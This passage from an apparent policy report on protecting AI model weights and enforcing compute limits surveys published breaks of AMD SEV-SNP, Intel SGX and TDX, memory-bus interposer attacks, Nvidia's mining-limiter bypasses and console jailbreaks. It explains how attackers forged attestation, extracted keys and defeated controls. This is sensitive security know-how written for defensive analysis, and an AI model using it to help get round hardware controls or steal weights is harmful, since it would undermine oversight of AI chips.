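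The flaw was as old as the product line. The first affected processors used AMD's Zen 1 design, from 2017, which puts it on the market for more than seven years before Google reported it. Google demonstrated forged microcode on Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 to its bulletin on 7 April 2025, which extended the problem to every EPYC generation then on sale. (Zen 5 servers had gone on sale in October 2024, about two weeks after Google's report, when it was far too late to change the silicon.)

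SEV-ES and SEV-SNP had each strengthened the protection of virtual machines without changing the check on microcode. Anyone who had discovered the flaw by March 2021 could have attacked SEV-SNP on the day it went on sale. There is no public evidence that anyone did. *Security Center* (2025), a notice from the server maker MiTAC, repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of the attack on any system. I would expect few reports even if such attacks had happened, because the customer inside a virtual machine sees little of what the host does, and a state would keep quiet.

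### How AMD restored trust

The repair took most of a year across the product line:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD |
| 13–16 December 2024 | AMD releases fixes to server makers for the first four EPYC generations |
| 21 January 2025 | News of the flaw leaks |
| 3 February 2025 | AMD and Google disclose it |
| 5 March 2025 | Google's date for releasing further details and tools |
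| April 2025 | AMD's target for fixing Zen 5 servers |
| May 2025 | AMD's target for the oldest embedded chips |

News of the flaw leaked through the supply chain when Asus, a computer maker, mentioned the patch on one of its update pages and a Google researcher drew attention to it on a public mailing list. According to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*, Google called its long silence a "one-off exception" to its usual disclosure policy and blamed the "deep supply chain" that had to deliver the fix. Google held back the details for another month so that customers could re-establish trust in their machines. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025) gives the same reason for the delay between fix and disclosure.

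AMD had to make its processors reject forged microcode and give remote customers a way to tell which processors did. New microcode fixed the first problem. The second also required new SEV firmware on some platforms. According to AMD, once an operator had updated the BIOS and restarted the server, a virtual machine could confirm the fix from its SEV-SNP attestation report. Intel used the same kind of trust recovery for SGX. AMD's bulletin gives no attestation values for the first two EPYC generations, which lack SEV-SNP, so their users had to trust the host's claim that the fix was installed.

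The repair was still causing problems more than a year later. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a guide named after the flaw's nickname, states that only a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer fixes the flaw completely. The repair also changed the format of AMD's signatures, and a machine with an old BIOS cannot verify the new format. Trying to load a new update could even make such a machine revert to the much older microcode stored in its BIOS. As a workaround, AMD designated a version from October 2025 as the last compatible one, and these machines do not update past it.

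So a computer whose owner never updated the BIOS can no longer receive later microcode through its operating system, whatever flaw that microcode addresses. In April 2026, Ubuntu had the necessary support in its newest release and was still working on it for earlier ones.

For weight protection, this is an unpleasant but manageable situation, because developers can refuse to send weights to machines without the fix.

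A signing flaw would do more damage to a compute limit. When firmware adds the limit to an existing chip, the limit's security depends partly on the update channel. Owners who could make the chip accept forged updates could replace the code that enforces the limit, and would then have little reason to install the vendor's fix.

### Six more months of quiet, then five breaks

No comparable attack on SEV-SNP drew attention for the rest of that spring and summer. Five then appeared in just over a year. The table lists them with the two earlier attacks.

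| Break | Access needed | What the attacker obtained | Publication | Fix for servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | Control of the hypervisor | Entry to a protected machine | November 2023 | Microcode at publication, third generation only |
| Microcode signing flaw | Administrator control of the host | Ability to defeat secrecy and integrity | February 2025 | December 2024; Zen 5 from April 2025 |
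| RMPocalypse | Administrator control of the host | Ability to undermine SEV-SNP's guarantees | October 2025 | Released with the disclosure |
| StackWarp | Control of the host | Secret keys and full control inside a protected machine | January 2026 | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Control of the host | Memory contents and forged attestation reports | April 2026 | November and December 2025 |
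| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus an add-in device | Memory contents, ability to alter them, and forged attestation reports | November 2026 | SEV firmware dated August 2026; BIOS package planned for December |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Register contents and a disk-encryption key | November 2026 | Microcode dated August 2026; BIOS package planned for November |

Three of the five attacks targeted the ownership table that made SEV-SNP better than its predecessors. The processor fills in this table while starting up, and the table can't protect anything until it exists. RMPocalypse, by two researchers at ETH Zurich, exploited what The Hacker News (2025) calls incomplete protections around the table, and AMD released fixes. Fabricked corrupted the table at start-up by another route, and after AMD fixed that too, Mior used a third. Some of the same people worked on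 all three. AMD's fixes closed each route, but a small academic group kept finding the next one within months.

StackWarp was a separate flaw in the processor core. Unmitigated Risk lists Zen 1 through Zen 5 as affected, so this flaw, too, had survived every change of generation. It could expose a private encryption key and let an attacker bypass password checks inside the virtual machine, according to The Hacker News (2026). But AMD started releasing microcode fixes six months before the attack was published. It also released server fixes for Fabricked four months before the public heard of that flaw. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the server fixes to between 26 November and 15 December.

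These long embargoes are normal for AMD. It says in its disclosure policy that most cases need longer than the common 90 days, because other companies have to integrate and ship the fix. An embargo makes customers safer if nobody else knows of the flaw, but if a state has found it independently, the embargo only prolongs the period in which the state can use it.

### Mior and Skyfall

The Mior and Skyfall attacks became public in the second week of November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated both attacks in laboratory tests on EPYC processors.

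Mior is the more damaging of the two. The team at ETH Zurich could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team made a malicious virtual machine's attestation reports describe harmless software. Even a developer who checked such a report perfectly would have sent the weights to the attacker. An optional SEV-SNP feature that hides the encrypted contents of memory from the hypervisor did not stop Mior.

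Mior requires the attacker to control the BIOS and the hypervisor and to have an add-in device, such as a graphics card, in the server. Someone who owns the server has all of this. The researchers stress that the attack falls within AMD's own threat model, since AMD tells customers that SEV-SNP does not trust the BIOS. They tested only one Zen 5 model. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected, but had no machines of those generations whose BIOS they could change.

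Skyfall, an attack by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, requires only control of the hypervisor. It builds on a family of timing leaks that AMD disclosed and patched in July 2025, so those patches were incomplete. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine set up to make the key easier to catch, but argues that a real attacker could succeed without that setup. Skyfall does not forge attestation reports, so it is less useful for impersonating an uncompromised machine, but the disk key may be all that someone stealing model weights needs.

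AMD's response to Mior and Skyfall followed the same pattern. It lists new SEV firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. The complete firmware packages, which server makers use to build BIOS updates, were to follow in November for Skyfall and December for Mior, with those for embedded chips later still. The Hacker News notes that customers have to get the BIOS update from their server's manufacturer. Anyone who depends on that update was therefore exposed to a published attack before the manufacturer had received the fix, and the usual patching delay lengthens that exposure. Machines stuck on the October 2025 microcode cannot load Skyfall's fix from the operating system.

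The same month, Google Cloud also warned customers about three flaws in Zen 5 server processors that could leak data between processes in a virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes the remedy as operating-system patches and a full stop and restart. Leaks between processes are a different danger from a host reading a protected machine, so these flaws do not belong in the table of SEV-SNP breaks.

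### Whether each redesign bought more time

SEV-SNP lasted two years and eight months before its first public break, compared with about a year for SEV. That break, CacheWarp, did not affect the fourth EPYC generation, which was the current one in November 2023. If only the newest hardware counts, the first break came in 2025, or in April 2024 if one includes a problem with the way Linux handled interrupts in protected machines.

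I doubt that this extra time would have meant much to a state. The microcode flaw was present under all three versions, and five people found it. They were unusually skilled and had a large company behind them, but RAND's OC4 level allows for a hundred people. The public dates show when researchers looked in the right place more than when the protection became breakable, which for the microcode flaw was the day of launch.

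The pace of new attacks since late 2025 also suggests that the design is not becoming steadily safer. Part of that pace must reflect growing interest from researchers, as more valuable work has moved into protected virtual machines and the same groups have become expert in attacking them. But researchers' interest is a fair proxy for that of intelligence services, and AI chips that enforced export rules would attract a lot of interest from both.

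AMD's record on updates is better. All seven breaks in the table have a fix, or a dated plan for one, on server chips with SEV-SNP. In May 2026, AMD also found or received reports of further flaws in its security processor and SEV-SNP, and supplied firmware for them (AMD, 2026). But updates could not add protection against tampering to the first two generations. That required new chips, which arrived in 2021, three years after SEVered, and protected only the customers who bought them. Attacks with devices on the memory bus, such as DDRop in September 2026, raise a similar problem for SEV-SNP.

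AMD does not fix every leak with a patch or a new chip. When researchers showed in 2026 that a hypervisor could learn about a protected machine's activity from features that manage shared resources, AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* classed the techniques as outside what SEV-SNP promises and advised software developers to write code whose timing and memory use do not depend on secrets. Intel gave SGX programmers the same task a decade earlier, and it is no easier for a large program, such as one that runs an AI model.

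AMD's sixth-generation EPYC processors, built on the new Zen 6 design, reached general availability in November 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *AMD showcases 6th Gen AMD EPYC processors*). A new generation is weak evidence that old flaws are gone, since Zen 5 came out with a flaw inherited from Zen 1.

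## Cheap devices on the memory bus and the limits of vendors' promises

A server's processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. Anyone who can open the server can fit a small circuit board, called a memory interposer, between a module and its slot. The interposer can read or alter traffic on the memory bus, the wires that link the processor to its memory. Enclaves and protected virtual machines encrypt this traffic, so an interposer should capture only scrambled data. But in the year from September 2025, researchers published four attacks in which cheap interposers defeated the protections in Intel's and AMD's server processors.

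Until then, cost had seemed to be a good defence. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that put the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, and notes that companies relying on enclaves often argued that physical attacks needed a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive instruments.

| Attack | Published | Memory type | Cost of the device | Products affected | What the attacker obtained |
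|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | SGX on servers | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 30 September 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | SGX on servers, SEV-SNP | Ability to read and change SGX memory; false SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX on servers, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel keys that vouch for attestation; signing keys from an AMD protected machine |
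| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | SGX on servers, TDX, SEV-SNP | On TDX, contents of protected machines and false attestation |

All four attacks require physical access to the server to install the device. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's software, which the server's owner already has.

### WireTap and Battering RAM, on older servers

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive standards for memory modules, and the first two attacks worked only on DDR4. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, and several of them had taken part in the earlier work on SGX. They recovered the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave with a device that only observed traffic on the memory bus. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* explains that someone with this key can pose as genuine SGX hardware. Foreshadow and SGAxe had also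 exposed attestation keys, but through processor flaws that Intel could patch.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that also interfered with the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affected all DDR4 systems that run SGX or SEV-SNP. Intel acknowledged that the researchers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reported that on AMD machines the researchers got the processor to certify a virtual machine with a backdoor as genuine. KU Leuven (2025) suggested that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could get the necessary access, and said that the attack leaves no trace.

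Keysight's article of 22 October 2025 reassured readers that the two attacks did not directly apply to DDR5 hardware or to TDX. Six days later, TEE.fail showed that a related attack worked against both.

### TEE.fail and DDRop, on current servers

Chuang and colleagues built their device from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day as the attack, lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected.

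The Intel key the team extracted belongs to the single Intel-signed enclave that certifies each machine's attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. With it, they could certify attestation keys they had made themselves and sign reports for software running with no protection. The machine had Intel's best status, "UpToDate", at the time. To their knowledge, nobody had previously extracted such a key from a TDX system with that status.

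The team then tested its results on real services. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, processes millions of dollars a month and uses TDX to stop the people who run its servers from exploiting its users. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could read its secret settings and trade ahead of users undetected. They also attacked the Secret Network, whose developers had replaced its master secret after an earlier team extracted it in 2022. The researchers obtained the new master secret by taking a key directly from the network's own enclave, without using the stolen Intel key. Better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have prevented this attack.

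AMD's Zen 5 feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor doesn't hide it from a device on the memory bus, and the team extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine that had the feature.

TEE.fail could only listen to memory traffic, needed bulky equipment, and slowed down the memory, which someone might notice. Less than a year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an attack without any of these drawbacks. It uses a compact board that runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. After that one visit, the attacker can do everything else through software.

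DDRop interfered with protected machines on both Intel and AMD platforms, but the researchers showed the most serious consequences on Intel's TDX. They read a victim machine's memory and left the machine running with its attestation status unchanged. They also got their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor, to pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News reported that the researchers call DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data from such systems.

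The parts for DDRop cost $159, which a hobbyist at RAND's lowest level, OC1, could afford. The first attack cost more, because that figure leaves out assembly and the research, which involved nine people from three universities and Google. But the researchers have published the board designs and firmware, as is common in academic security work, so later attackers can skip most of that effort.

### What vendors gave up to protect large memories

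These attacks exploit a compromise that Intel had already described in March 2021. The original SGX, for personal computers, could detect changes to memory (integrity) and the restoration of old contents (freshness). It also encrypted the same value differently each time the processor wrote it, so an observer could not tell when a value recurred.

Freshness requires the processor to keep a record for every piece of protected memory. SGX used a tree of counters, with the top inside the chip, where nobody could alter it from outside. To check each read from protected memory, the processor might have to fetch several levels of the tree as well.

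The tree worked well for small memories. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025, a republication of Intel's 2021 paper) explains that each extra level multiplies the memory the tree can cover by eight, but takes up more storage and adds more reads. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of encrypted memory to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. At eight times per level, that would take four more levels.

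Intel dropped the tree instead. Johnson and colleagues write that protection then added only a small delay to each memory access. Dropping the tree also freed the storage it had occupied. Customers could put whole applications inside an enclave, on servers with several processors, and later run whole virtual machines under TDX. An AI model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 250 times what the old scheme could cover. Without some such compromise, the host processor could hardly have protected AI workloads.

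Intel added other checks to try to keep the protection against hostile software, but gave up much of the protection against hardware attacks. In the 2021 paper's table comparing the two versions of SGX, the entries for integrity and replay (the reuse of old data) under physical attacks change from "yes" to "no". The entry for secrecy is still "yes", but a footnote limits this to an adversary who sees the encrypted data once, not one who watches as the system changes it.

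The footnote is there because the new encryption is deterministic, so the same value in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. Someone who watches for long enough can learn from the repetitions, and WireTap and TEE.fail exploited this. DDRop exploited the lack of a freshness check. As De Meulemeester and colleagues put it, the processor can confirm that memory is encrypted, but not that it is current. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for dealing with physical attacks, notes that current enclaves generally use deterministic encryption, and that the old consumer version of SGX resisted this type of attack because it varied the encryption on every write.

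The first of these four attacks came about four and a half years after Intel's paper. That interval is little evidence of how long the design would have held against a state, which could have read the footnote in 2021 and seen the opportunity without an academic team's help. The old design would not have been safe overall either, since Foreshadow and SGAxe extracted attestation keys from it by other routes.

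### How TEE.fail affected Nvidia without breaking a GPU

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This protection cannot operate on its own, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University. Each protected GPU depends on a virtual machine on the host, which is itself protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. That virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and it has the privileges to configure the GPU. Anyone who compromises the virtual machine therefore also undermines the GPU's protection.

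Intel's documentation for its attestation service describes the processor's and the GPU's reports as independent evidence. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report with the key they had stolen and presented it alongside a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. The two reports passed the checks of two AI-related applications, including a front end for a language model, while the work ran with no protection.

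Nothing in the GPU had failed. TEE.fail did not extract its identity key, which Gu and colleagues describe as unique to each chip, burned in at manufacture and readable only by one security processor inside the GPU. The GPU's report was genuine, but it proved only that a sound Nvidia GPU existed somewhere. The customer relied on the host for evidence that this GPU was in the server asking for the data, and that evidence was false.

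In the hospital example, a dishonest customer who had extracted a key from one up-to-date Intel processor could use it to attest falsely that an unprotected machine was secure. The developer would find both reports valid and send the key that unlocks the weights.

Weights already inside a GPU are harder to reach with these devices, because the GPU's main memory sits in the same package as the chip and has no slot for an interposer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves this memory unencrypted, while the first Blackwell chips encrypt it. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip. That is an obstacle for most thieves, but a state could afford to ruin a few chips.

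The danger on a rented server depends on who has physical access to it. If a cloud company guards the building well, an outside thief has to recruit someone who works there. The danger from a captured server depends partly on timing. To fit an interposer, the attacker has to remove a memory module. On ordinary servers that requires switching the machine off, which erases the weights from working memory. The server would then have to request the key to the weights again. A developer who knew of the capture could refuse, but one who didn't know would receive a convincing report from the server.

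The four attacks would defeat only some kinds of compute limit. None of them extracted a key from a GPU or changed its firmware, so a meter and licence check entirely inside the GPU would have survived, but a limit that relied on the host to report what its GPUs were doing would not. Even if each server needed its own interposer, 100,000 GPUs in servers of eight would need 12,500 devices. These would cost about $2 million, well within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation.

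The chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules depend on the host in the same way. Nvidia's release notes list the H20 and H800 as supporting confidential mode with either Intel or AMD hosts.

### "Out of scope"

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, as it had stated in its 2021 paper. Intel (2025) therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It said the next day that TEE.fail did not change this position. According to SC Media, AMD also considered TEE.fail out of scope, and neither company planned to issue mitigations.

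According to CyberInsider, the researchers notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August 2025, so the companies had some time to consider their answer. But Intel had no good fix for existing chips, because it told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change how the memory encryption works. Trust recovery could not help either, since the vulnerable machines were already fully updated.

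Vendors have a good case for leaving physical security to the operator at a well-run cloud site. Intel had published the limits of its design years before anyone exploited them so cheaply. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 describes the threat model as primarily a malicious or compromised host environment, meaning software such as the hypervisor, the operating system and the BIOS. Protection against a hacker who has taken over a cloud company's systems is valuable even if it does not stop a technician with an interposer. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way.

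But vendors' product descriptions have not always made this division of labour clear. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists "simple physical attack protection" among TDX's key security objectives, with memory probing as an example. Intel could reply that it meant simple probing, such as a single look at the encrypted data, which would be consistent with the 2021 footnote. The difference between a single look and repeated observation mattered more when the equipment for repeated observation cost $170,000.

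Systems with GPUs have a similar mismatch. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model includes attackers who intercept traffic between the processor and the GPU or physically remove the GPU, and Nvidia encrypts that link. Nvidia's model also builds on the host processor's threat model, which Gu and colleagues take to include attackers with physical access to the machine. But Intel and AMD exclude attacks that use a device in the memory slots, so a customer who buys the complete system gets the weaker of the two protections.

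Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. This overstates what Intel's published threat model covers, but it is right about why many customers want an enclave. Chuang and colleagues found the same gap between vendors' threat models and customers' expectations among blockchain projects, which often let anyone with a valid attestation report join from anywhere. Those projects had adopted enclaves so that users would not have to trust the operator, but the vendors had assumed that users could trust the operator with the hardware.

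Controls on AI chips would often have the same gap. If a state owns the data centre, its own guards protect the building, and they would keep out the developer or the regulator while its engineers opened the servers. Even a reputable company's site may offer little protection against the government of the country it is in. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement or a government among the ways an attacker could get to a machine, alongside corrupt insiders and tampering in the supply chain. For this adversary, the vendors' exclusion removes most of what the control was meant to achieve. (An owner of AMD servers may not even need a device on the memory bus, since XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes forging valid attestation reports without one.)

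Some enclave users have responded by checking where a machine is as well as what it is. Chuang and colleagues describe services that verify that a processor is in a secure cloud site. They also describe a stricter approach, in which customers accept only specific processors they know are in safe places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their machines. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify which machines' certificates they hold, so that customers can judge how well those machines are physically protected.

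These measures would prevent an attacker from using a key stolen from an unknown server to gain access everywhere else. They may be enough for a developer renting capacity from a large cloud company. But they depend on trust in the operator, and nobody could credibly vouch for a server whose operator is the suspected thief. For example, a hospital that wanted to steal the weights could certify its own server room.

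### Hardware that covers more physical attacks

Intel already offers a stronger option, called cryptographic integrity, on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and on the Xeon 6 models with performance cores. It stores a short check value with each piece of memory so that the processor can detect many kinds of alteration. Intel recommended it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But the check values occupy space that would otherwise hold error-correction codes, so a server that uses them has less protection against ordinary memory faults.

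The option still does not provide freshness. In a technical paper revised in April, Intel (2026) rates its protection against physical attacks as partial for secrecy and integrity, and absent for replay. DDRop confirmed that rating five months later. In the stronger mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could no longer switch a victim's machine into the debug mode that exposed its memory, but they could still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they controlled. A developer who trusted that attestation would send the weights to the attacker's machine, so the stronger mode would not prevent the theft.

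The April paper also suggests that programmers mix random values into sensitive data to make repetitions harder to recognise. Doing this once merely slows the observer. Changing the values on every write works better but needs extra storage, which brings back some of the overhead Intel had removed by dropping the tree.

TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a press release from 12 November 2026, announces versions of AMD's Versal chips designed to resist physical tampering. Versal chips combine ordinary processor cores with AI circuits and programmable logic. In the new versions, a second piece of silicon, fitted with sensors, covers the back of the main chip, and the device will not start if someone has removed or tampered with this cover.

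That protects against an attacker who tries to reach the circuits through the back of the chip. The announcement describes no new protection for external memory, which the interposers attacked. It also concerns embedded chips, for uses such as defence systems and network equipment, rather than EPYC servers. Protecting the memory slots as well would take either encryption with freshness or an enclosure around the whole server that erases the server's keys when opened. AMD expects the first samples of the tamper-resistant Versal chips in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028.

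## Nvidia's mining limiter and the locks on game consoles

Unlike the makers of enclaves, who assume that whoever runs a server will not attack its hardware, console makers assume that their customers will. They sell locked machines to millions of people, some of whom want to remove the lock and have years to try. The owner of an AI chip with a compute limit would be in the same position, as were the buyers of certain graphics cards from 2021 that Nvidia had designed to run one kind of calculation slowly.

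### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many. A miner's computer repeats a calculation many millions of times a second, and the network pays roughly in proportion to speed. According to IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, an Nvidia spokesperson confirmed that Ether was considered the most profitable coin to mine on graphics cards.

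Nvidia responded by making its next card, the RTX 3060, unattractive to miners. According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver (the software a computer uses to control the card) would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve the mining speed, while games would run as before. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021.

Miners and the developers of mining programs both stood to profit from a bypass. Miners who restored the full speed would double their income from the same hardware, and the developers usually take a small share of what their users earn. Nvidia had mixed interests, because it was also launching a separate line of cards for miners, without display outputs.

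Opinions differed on how strong the lock was. Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo said it was "not just a driver thing", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another, which was supposed to prevent anyone from removing the limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that hacking a single driver would let miners unlock every RTX 3060.

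No hacking was needed to remove the limiter, because by 16 March, 19 days after the RTX 3060's launch, Nvidia had released a test driver without it, as Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia said that it had included internal development code by mistake, and withdrew the driver. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* noted that copies were easy to find on other websites. According to PC Invasion, the unlock did not work for several cards in one machine.

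The cross-checks between driver, chip and firmware did not help here because the unlocked driver was Nvidia's own. Any company that enforces a compute limit will probably have similar unlocked software for its engineers, and a leak of it could do as much damage as a successful attack.

Nvidia replaced the limiter within three months. HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* describes a second revision of the RTX 3060 that shipped from mid-May and required a newer driver. From late May, Nvidia also put the limiter on newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that these would be labeled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, because earlier cards of the same models had been sold without the limiter.

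Nvidia did not add the limiter to cards it had already sold. Tom's Hardware thought the company could not have done so without a major uproar. Owners of existing AI chips have much more to lose, and they would also resist proposals to add compute limits through firmware.

The second version lasted about three months before its first partial bypass. In August 2021 the mining program NBMiner got LHR cards to about 70 percent of their full speed, which earned miners roughly 40 percent more than the limited speed did. The limiter was still active, but the program avoided triggering its full effect.

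In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$, whose members included British teenagers, broke into Nvidia's network and stole employee credentials and proprietary information. The group demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove the mining limiter, but Nvidia did not comply. The stolen data included certificates for signing software, which other criminals soon used to make malware look legitimate. States have also stolen signing keys.

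On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on nearly all LHR cards. Other mining programs did the same within days. There is no public evidence that NiceHash used anything Lapsus$ had stolen.

Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter in a driver that October. The full bypass had therefore made money for only about four months. For most of the preceding year, LHR cards had earned miners substantially less than unlimited ones, so the limiter was partly effective before it failed.

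Both bypasses spread as downloads and cost almost nothing per card, so an owner of 100,000 cards could have unlocked them about as easily as an owner of one.

The partial bypass also points to a weakness in any limit that depends on detecting a forbidden kind of work. Miners could change their programs until the limiter responded less strongly. A developer could similarly try to disguise model training as a permitted use. The meter in an offline licensing scheme is less exposed to this because it counts all the chip's work, whatever its purpose.

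### The Nintendo Switch and its permanent flaw

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017. Hackers found flaws in its software within the first year, and Nintendo fixed them with updates. In April 2018, about 13 months after launch, two groups published a flaw that no update could fix. The groups had found it independently, as happened with Foreshadow the same year.

The flaw was in the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs when it starts. Manufacturers fix this code in the silicon so that nobody can tamper with it, but this also prevents them from repairing it. Each later stage of the start-up depends on the boot ROM to check that the next software is genuine, so an attacker who controls the boot ROM can control everything that runs after it.

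Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million Switches by the end of March 2018, and all of them had the flaw. Exploiting it required physical access to the console but hardly any money. From the middle of 2018, Nintendo sold consoles with a corrected chip. It could also ban a hacked console from its online services, but it could not lock the console again.

A group called Team Xecuter built a business on demand for piracy, selling devices that unlocked the Switch. Its later devices, for the corrected models, had to be installed inside the console. American prosecutors charged three of its members in 2020.

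The Switch used Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip, and the flaw was in Nvidia's boot code. Other products with the same chip were vulnerable too. This is only weak reason for caution about Nvidia's AI chips, since the Tegra X1 is from a different product line and about a decade old.

A flaw like this would be close to the worst case for a compute limit. New chips would be safe from it, as the corrected Switches were, but every chip already sold could run without restriction until it became obsolete.

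### How the Xbox One lasted twelve years

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013. Woods reports in *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"* that Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating-system security, called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced". Nobody publicly broke its main protection until March 2026. It had lasted more than 12 years, about eleven times as long as the Switch's boot code.

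Researchers had got part of the way in 2024 with an attack called Collateral Damage, which gave them full control of the part of the system that runs apps on both the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series consoles. But De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* relays a developer's explanation that this was not a jailbreak. It did not allow piracy, and owners could already control the same part by switching on Microsoft's official developer mode. Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app that the attack relied on, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

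The 2026 attack, which security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented at the RE//verse conference under the name Bliss, went much further. TechSpot reports that it gives full control of the system, from the boot ROM up, and can expose private keys and encrypted firmware. It causes electrical faults in the chip while the console starts. Microsoft cannot patch the code it targets because that code is fixed in the silicon.

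According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the attack works only on the original model, not the later Xbox One S or One X, requires changes to the console's circuit board, and would be very hard to repeat at home. Microsoft released the One S in 2016, so the attack broke a design that had been superseded for almost ten years. TechSpot expects little practical harm to Microsoft.

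TechSpot mentions speculation about a device that would automate the attack. Someone may eventually build one, but each owner would have to physically install it, whereas a download could unlock every graphics card.

Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, describes two design choices that help explain the long delay. Microsoft protected each layer of software separately and tied it to keys that changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. The boot ROM was the only part outside this arrangement, so Microsoft kept it very small and gave it several defences against physical interference.

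Microsoft's engineers had also planned from the start for attacks by the console's owner. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) describes a 2019 talk in which one of them, Tony Chen, explained how his team had tried to make the Xbox One more secure than earlier Xboxes. Its predecessor, the Xbox 360, had been broken by an attack that also caused faults during start-up. According to TechSpot, Microsoft designed the Xbox One to remove the openings for such attacks.

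Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to study the boot ROM because so little of its operation was visible from outside, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). This slowed the work, but one researcher could still do it. An intelligence service with a chip laboratory would have had better instruments from the start.

AMD made the Xbox One's processor to Microsoft's requirements. AMD's EPYC server chips, on sale from 2017, accepted forged microcode for more than seven years. The difference suggests that a chipmaker can build a much stronger lock when a customer insists on protection against the device's owner and is willing to design the whole product around it.

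### Who wanted to break each console

Attackers' motives, rather than engineering, explain part of the gap between the consoles. Before the Xbox One, some people attacked consoles to pirate games, while others wanted to run Linux or programs they had written themselves. On the original Xbox, in the early 2000s, all these groups worked on the same lock. Sony officially supported Linux on the rival PlayStation 2, so hobbyists who wanted Linux had less reason to attack it.

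Since 2016, Microsoft has offered a developer mode on ordinary Xbox One consoles that lets owners run their own software without breaking the console's locks. This removed a legitimate motive for some of the most skilled hackers to attack those locks, although pirates still wanted to break them to run copied games.

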